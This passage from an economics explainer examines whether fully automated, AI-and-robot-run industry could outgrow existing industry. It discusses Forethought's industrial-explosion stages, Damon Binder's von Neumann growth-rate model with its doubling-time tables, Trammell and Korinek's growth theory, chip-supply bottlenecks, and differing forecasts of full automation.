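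Delaying a technology can also cause harm. A 2017 RAND study cited by Semafor found that introducing driverless cars when they are only a little safer than human drivers could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths over three decades, more than waiting for much better ones would. Kapoor and colleagues say driverless cars are already safer than human drivers and criticise the resistance to them, though some researchers doubt that the safety record is good enough to prove this. In this case, the "normal technology" camp wants faster diffusion.

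### Firms built around AI

AI companies themselves organise their work around AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, because its staff understand the technology, much of the work is software, and computers can test many of the results. A maker of brake shoes has these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all.

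There is little good data on how much business AI-centred firms have taken from established ones, but Salter's rule suggests they should do best where established firms have little sunk cost. Suppose an established accounting firm spends $90 on each job, nearly all of it wages, and a newcomer can do the same job for $50. Sunk costs give the old firm little protection because it has to pay the $90 again for every job, whereas an old steelworks can keep using a furnace it has already paid for.

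The accounting firm can also retrofit, because it can rent the same AI models as its rival. If it captures half of the possible saving, its cost falls to $70. It can then survive only if customers will pay at least $20 more per job for its reputation and licences, or to avoid the trouble of switching. They may not do so for a routine tax return, but they could pay far more than that for the audit of a large company.

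The size of the newcomer's advantage therefore depends on how badly established firms convert. Evidence from American factories suggests they often struggle, although it mostly concerns older kinds of AI. The advantage also depends on the industry, because a new accounting firm can expand by renting more computing power, while a new steelmaker has to build another mill. AI-centred firms should therefore be able to take over routine office work well before heavy industry, even if AI becomes equally good at both.

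## Whether automated industry could outgrow existing industry: the growth models

A new steelmaker has to build a mill before it can win customers, and for now people have to do most of the building. If AI and robots could do all of it, including making more robots, new industry might grow so fast that existing factories became a small part of the total while most of them were still running. In the main models of such an economy, it doubles in size about every year after a slower start lasting several years. The models assume that machines can do every job the new industry needs, and don't test whether that will happen.

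### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories, which build more again. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe it in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect it to begin after AI has started to automate research and other mental work, and to pass through three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI plans production and advises manual workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can follow what they do.
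2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines take over physical work, including the work of making more of themselves.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of products. Smaller things tend to be faster to build, and some bacteria can double in hours.

The first stage is largely a retrofit, because it puts AI in charge of existing workers and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

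| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | About 2 times |
| Organisations are better run | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual work | About 2 times |
| All three together | About 10 times |

This estimate is very rough. The first two gains may overlap, since the best-run firms probably employ some of the best workers. Twice as many workers can't make twice as much without more machines and materials. American plants that adopted older kinds of AI became less productive at first, which suggests that a large gain would take time even if it is possible.

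Whatever its size, the gain happens only once. The feedback loop starts in the second stage, when factories can produce their own workers.

### How long robots would take to double

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of robots in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with the capital they use. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The page gives both figures in billions by mistake.) If manufacturers made only new factories and machines, they would need about two years to double their physical capital. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they expect AI to manage factories much better than people do.

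The two-year figure leaves out compounding. If each new machine started producing more machines immediately, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years. But the figure also leaves out the capital needed by the mines, power stations and other suppliers that manufacturers depend on, and power stations need a lot of it.

The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because rapid growth would require new robot factories. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers who now add to a robot's cost.

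Both methods give a doubling time near one year, but only after large adjustments, so their agreement is weak evidence. For comparison, the number of robots worldwide most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

Growth could also accelerate as robots become cheaper. Based on the history of costs in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings and each of the first three takes a year, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into six years, which is impossible, so something else would have to limit the process.

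Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts such comparisons as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about machines. Unlike fruit flies, a growing robot industry would also have to build power stations.

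### How fast an economy can copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, includes the power stations in his model. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a 2026 series, uses the US government's latest detailed input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out. In the model, AI and robots replace all human labour, but every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 production methods.

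Let *x* be a list of every industry's yearly output and *x*′ the rate at which it grows. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, all output has three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *Bx*′

*A* contains the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for capital that wears out, and *B* the capital needed for each extra dollar of yearly output. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then *x*′ = *gx*, and

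(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* that solves this equation with a positive output for every industry. It is the fastest rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

Suppose the economy has only one industry, a machine maker that needs $1 of capital for each $1 of machines it makes a year. Of each $1 of output, it uses 50 cents as parts and materials and 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment. The remaining 40 cents can become new capital, so *g* is 0.4. The doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, or about 1.7 years.

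The table shows Binder's results for the whole US economy as he adds more costs. "Round the clock" still allows for maintenance and other unavoidable stops.

| Costs included | Growth rate, current hours | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy that need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
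| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Robots have little effect in this table because *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes they are cheap. A robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the second row falls by more than 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46, although Binder writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The economy would still double in a year and a half.

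Energy could slow growth more than the table suggests. Binder estimates that oil would run short after a few doublings, and that burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the electricity, at costs projected for 2030, the growth rate would fall from the table's 0.70 to 0.45, before any construction delays. Four hours of storage wouldn't last the night, as solar users in Pakistan have found, so the actual cost would be higher.

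Construction delays matter because capital produces nothing while someone is still building it. Suppose capital produces *a* times its own value each year, and new capital takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate then satisfies

*g* = *a* · exp(−*g*τ)

If *a* is 0.8, a delay of half a year lowers growth from 0.8 to 0.59, and a delay of two years lowers it to 0.38. Delays also limit the gains from better technology. With a half-year delay, capital that is ten times as productive makes the economy grow only about four times as fast.

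The average delay is shorter than the construction time because builders add materials gradually. Binder assumes six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

### Starting from a small robot sector

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of products, which the US economy does not. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the US today, and construction makes up about 20%, compared with 5%. The time needed to outgrow existing industry therefore depends on the starting mix of products as well as the growth rate.

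Binder's simplest case is an autonomous sector, a group of industries run by AI and robots that can produce all its own inputs. It starts with nothing. Investors put a fraction *s* of the existing economy's yearly output *Y* into it, and it reinvests everything it makes. If *K* is its capital, then

*K*′ = *gK* + *sY*

Multiplying by exp(−*gt*) and integrating from a start at zero gives

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(exp(*gt*) − 1)

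Let κ be the amount of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. The sector produces as much as the whole existing economy when *K* = κ*Y*, so total output has doubled after

*t* = (1/*g*) · ln(1 + *g*κ/*s*)

years, if existing output stays constant. This table uses a κ of 3, roughly the US figure.

| Growth rate of the autonomous sector | *s* = 13% | *s* = 1% | *s* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
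| 0.6 | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.3 | 6.9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 0.1 | 12 years | 34 years | 57 years |

The first row is close to Binder's results of about 5 years at 13% and 12 years at 0.1%. American businesses and households invest about 13% of GDP in buildings and equipment, so 13% is roughly an upper limit. The lowest figure, 0.1%, is about $29 billion a year, which a single large technology company could spend.

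If the sector grows at 0.6, cutting the investment by more than 99% delays the doubling by only eight years, because most of the sector's later capital comes from its own factories. A small group of investors could therefore start the process without much support from established industry. But the delay is much longer if the sector grows slowly. At a growth rate of 0.1, investors who start small would wait more than half a century for the doubling, at least as long as minimills took to replace integrated steelworks.

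### Starting from today's factories

The simple case assumes that investors can turn money into whatever machines the new sector needs. In practice, they would soon run short of machine tools. Binder therefore also modelled the transition with 71 industries, each limited by its installed capacity. A hypothetical planner chooses which industries to expand, without letting people's consumption fall below its current level.

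Machinery and metal production double within months in this model because they start from a low level. Energy grows the slowest of the essential industries because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size.

With factories running round the clock and no construction lag, energy output doubles for the first time after 2.4 years, for the second time after 3.8 and for the third time after 4.9. The table shows how lags and limits on saving affect the first doubling.

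| Highest share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With a half-year lag and 50% saving, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years, because by then the economy makes many more of the products it needs to grow. If there is no lag and factories run round the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

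Binder acknowledges that the actual start could be slower, since investors might hesitate and early automated builders would still be learning. It could also be faster if much of industry were already automated by then.

### Why dismantling old plants saves little

Binder also let the planner demolish existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts. This brought the first doubling forward by a few months at most, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of their value. Most existing capital makes things that people still need. Much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making machines.

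If this is right, the new industry could outgrow the old without removing it, as in the fast case of the share formula for a growing capital stock. Most of the roughly $50 trillion of buildings, machines and other fixed assets in the US could stay in place, and their age would hardly matter.

However, Binder's detailed model depends on old factories in another way, because it assumes a complete retrofit, with AI and robots already running every existing plant at the start. Running those plants round the clock instead of at current hours cuts the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4, which saves far more time than dismantling them does. If the retrofit took five years, or temporarily made plants less productive, the bypass would start later or more slowly. An autonomous sector would also need existing steelworks and toolmakers at first.

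Those incumbents could boom at first. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction, which would give idle factories a reason to reopen and might lead them to hire more people. Under Salter's rule, old plants would close only after new factories had pushed prices back down far enough.

### Cheap buildings that don't last

In a fast-growing economy, it makes sense to build things that wear out sooner. Ignoring taxes, an asset that costs *P* and loses a fraction δ of its value each year has to earn about *P*(*r* + δ) a year, where *r* is the return its owner could get elsewhere. Suppose a company can choose between a factory that costs $100 million and loses 3.3% of its value a year, and a flimsier one that costs $60 million and loses 10%.

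| Return available elsewhere | Yearly cost of the durable factory | Yearly cost of the flimsy factory |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.3 million | $9 million |
| 80% | $83.3 million | $54 million |

At a return of 5%, the durable factory is cheaper. At 80%, near the von Neumann rate, the flimsy one is much cheaper because the company can invest the $40 million it saves in other machines that quickly reproduce themselves.

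New sites would also allow savings that are hard to make in an old plant. A factory without people needs no offices, and its vehicles need no drivers' cabs. Binder estimates that removing these, along with services like payroll, would raise the growth rate to 0.88, even after allowing for construction delays. Lighter equipment, better management and methods that use more robot labour and less machinery would raise it further to about 1.3, a doubling time of six or seven months.

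Some of the older methods are known from American industry in 1947, which used more workers and less capital per unit of output than it does today. That would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. But these estimates are less reliable than the one-year figure. For his most optimistic case, Binder got the limits on how cheaply companies could build each type of equipment from the AI model Claude, with no engineering data to support them. All the faster scenarios also assume that permits take no time.

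Binder's most extreme estimate is for energy: a minimal solar power system, designed to last only one year, could double in weeks if robots did the work. Epoch AI knows of no other public analysis that works out such a technology in detail under explicit assumptions about AI. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale yet. Robots and chips also have more complicated supply chains, which might not grow as fast.

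### What full automation does to growth in economic theory

Economists who study full automation with much simpler models also find rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review this work. In today's economy, extra machines become less useful when there are too few workers to run them. If machines can do everything that people do, output becomes

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

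where *K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of workers, and *A* and *B* what each produces. The workers' part soon becomes negligible. If people save a fraction *s* of output and machines wear out at a rate *d*, the economy approaches a growth rate of *sA* − *d*, which is a one-industry version of Binder's calculation. If technology also improves *A*, growth keeps accelerating.

Land and other natural resources could slow this down. In one version of the model, growth settles at

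*g* = *g*ₐ / (1 − α)

where *g*ₐ is the rate of technical progress and α is the share of output that goes to everything that can accumulate. Today that means capital, with a share of about a third, so technical progress of 1% a year supports growth of about 1.5%. If machines replaced workers and natural resources earned the remaining 5%, the same progress would support growth of 20%.

That is still only about a third of Binder's rate, and growth would eventually stop without technical progress. Binder's rate describes the first few doublings, before resources become a serious limit, while Trammell and Korinek's formula describes the long run.

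Automating research alone would raise growth much less. With a typical estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, long-run growth in output per person rises from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, it rises from 0.33% to 0.5%. Trammell and Korinek add that automated research could raise growth much more if research on chips and software stays as productive as it has been. Automated research could also lead sooner to machines that automate everything else, but factories would still need workers until those machines exist.

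### Chip factories

Chips could hold back an autonomous economy even though they make up a small part of its costs. A plant for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion and usually takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A wafer can take months to pass through the plant, and engineers need many such runs to find out why some chips fail. AI could analyse each failure much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next wafer. The industry association SEMI has projected that advanced chip capacity will grow 14% a year, a rate that would double it in just over five years.

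Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that companies can make up for long lead times by starting more plants earlier. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy. He concedes that his model could miss a chip bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. Spending more helps only if ASML and its suppliers can expand. If the most advanced chips remained scarce, robots might be able to use older, easier-to-make ones, but that depends on how much computing power they need. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of about 10,000.

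Much of the knowledge in a chip plant is also unwritten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee's example is harsher than any likely transition, because experienced staff could spend years teaching the AI.

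### Work that still needs people

Full automation is the assumption most likely to be wrong, at least at first. Binder argues that a few tasks left to people would limit growth less than people think. If people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, provided everyone moved to that task.

A model in Trammell and Korinek gives the same limit for the strictest case, in which no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. But an economy that doubles every year reaches twenty times its size in just over four years. Growth would then slow unless machines could do the remaining tasks by that time.

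Binder's argument also requires people to be in the right place with the right skills. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, an accountant in Ohio can't do that work.

Robots also have to be durable or easy to repair. In Binder's model, a robot earns about $5,000 a week. If a motor in its elbow fails every week, the robot is worth running only if the repair costs less than that and a person or another robot can do it quickly. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Binder's model reaches hundreds of millions in eight years. Cotra expects robots' intelligence to be a bigger obstacle than their hardware, in which case better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Current production in factories such as Tesla's is too small to show who is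 right.

### Diffusion, regulation and demand

Binder thinks slow adoption would at worst cause a delay, even though new technologies have usually taken decades to spread. He thinks AI workers would enter the economy more like skilled immigrants than like a new kind of machine, and that a few years of slow adoption would matter little compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will exist.

Whether he is right depends on what the slow adoption affects. If it only reduces the money investors put in at the start, the simple model gives a delay of several years. But if every new factory runs into the same obstacles, the growth rate itself falls, and the delay can last decades. Binder's lags also exclude order backlogs, such as the one for transformers that is already delaying data centres.

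Investors may not behave like Binder's planner either. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, an AI economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, and investors who value AI correctly leave it at the low one. A period of excessive optimism can lead them to fund enough construction to reach the high level, but if they correct their mistake too soon, the transition fails even though the technology works.

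Regulation could change the shape of growth as well as delay it. A company can apply early for a permit that always takes two years, so a predictable wait need not slow growth for long. But if a regulator can approve only 20 large plants a year, the number of plants grows in a straight line, however fast robots can build them. Binder replies that an autonomous economy could be built almost anywhere, so companies would move to places that allowed it, and those places would soon be much richer. He also discusses why competition would make it hard for countries to keep growth low in Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* The argument that companies would move is stronger for robot factories than for housing or hospitals, which have to be near the people who use them.

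Some readers of Binder's series ask who would buy so much output. Binder says that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in three or four years. After that, growth would depend on people wanting new kinds of goods, or on companies and governments continuing to build to stay ahead of each other. An arms race could use up almost any amount of output.

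### From a possible rate to a likely one

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) argues that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The von Neumann rate is the maximum growth rate for the production methods in the model. A real economy could grow more slowly for many reasons, including mistakes by companies that Binder's planner never makes. Better production methods could also raise the maximum.

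The calculation does help show what the disagreement is about. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and accepts that they may be right. Anyone who expects both full automation and slow growth would need to explain what keeps the growth rate far below 0.6. In Binder's figures, expensive robots and scarce minerals are not enough to keep it that low, though several obstacles together might be.

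Trammell and Korinek don't estimate probabilities either, but they argue that full automation will probably come eventually. If wages keep rising, a machine that can do all human work will at some point be cheaper than a person, even if machines never improve, though this could take a very long time.

Cotra and Lee forecast when AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves without any human help, which is a stricter condition than Binder's model needs. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Their forecasts differ by much more than the four or five years that energy output takes to double in Binder's model, so for now the date of full automation is a larger source of uncertainty than the speed of growth afterwards.
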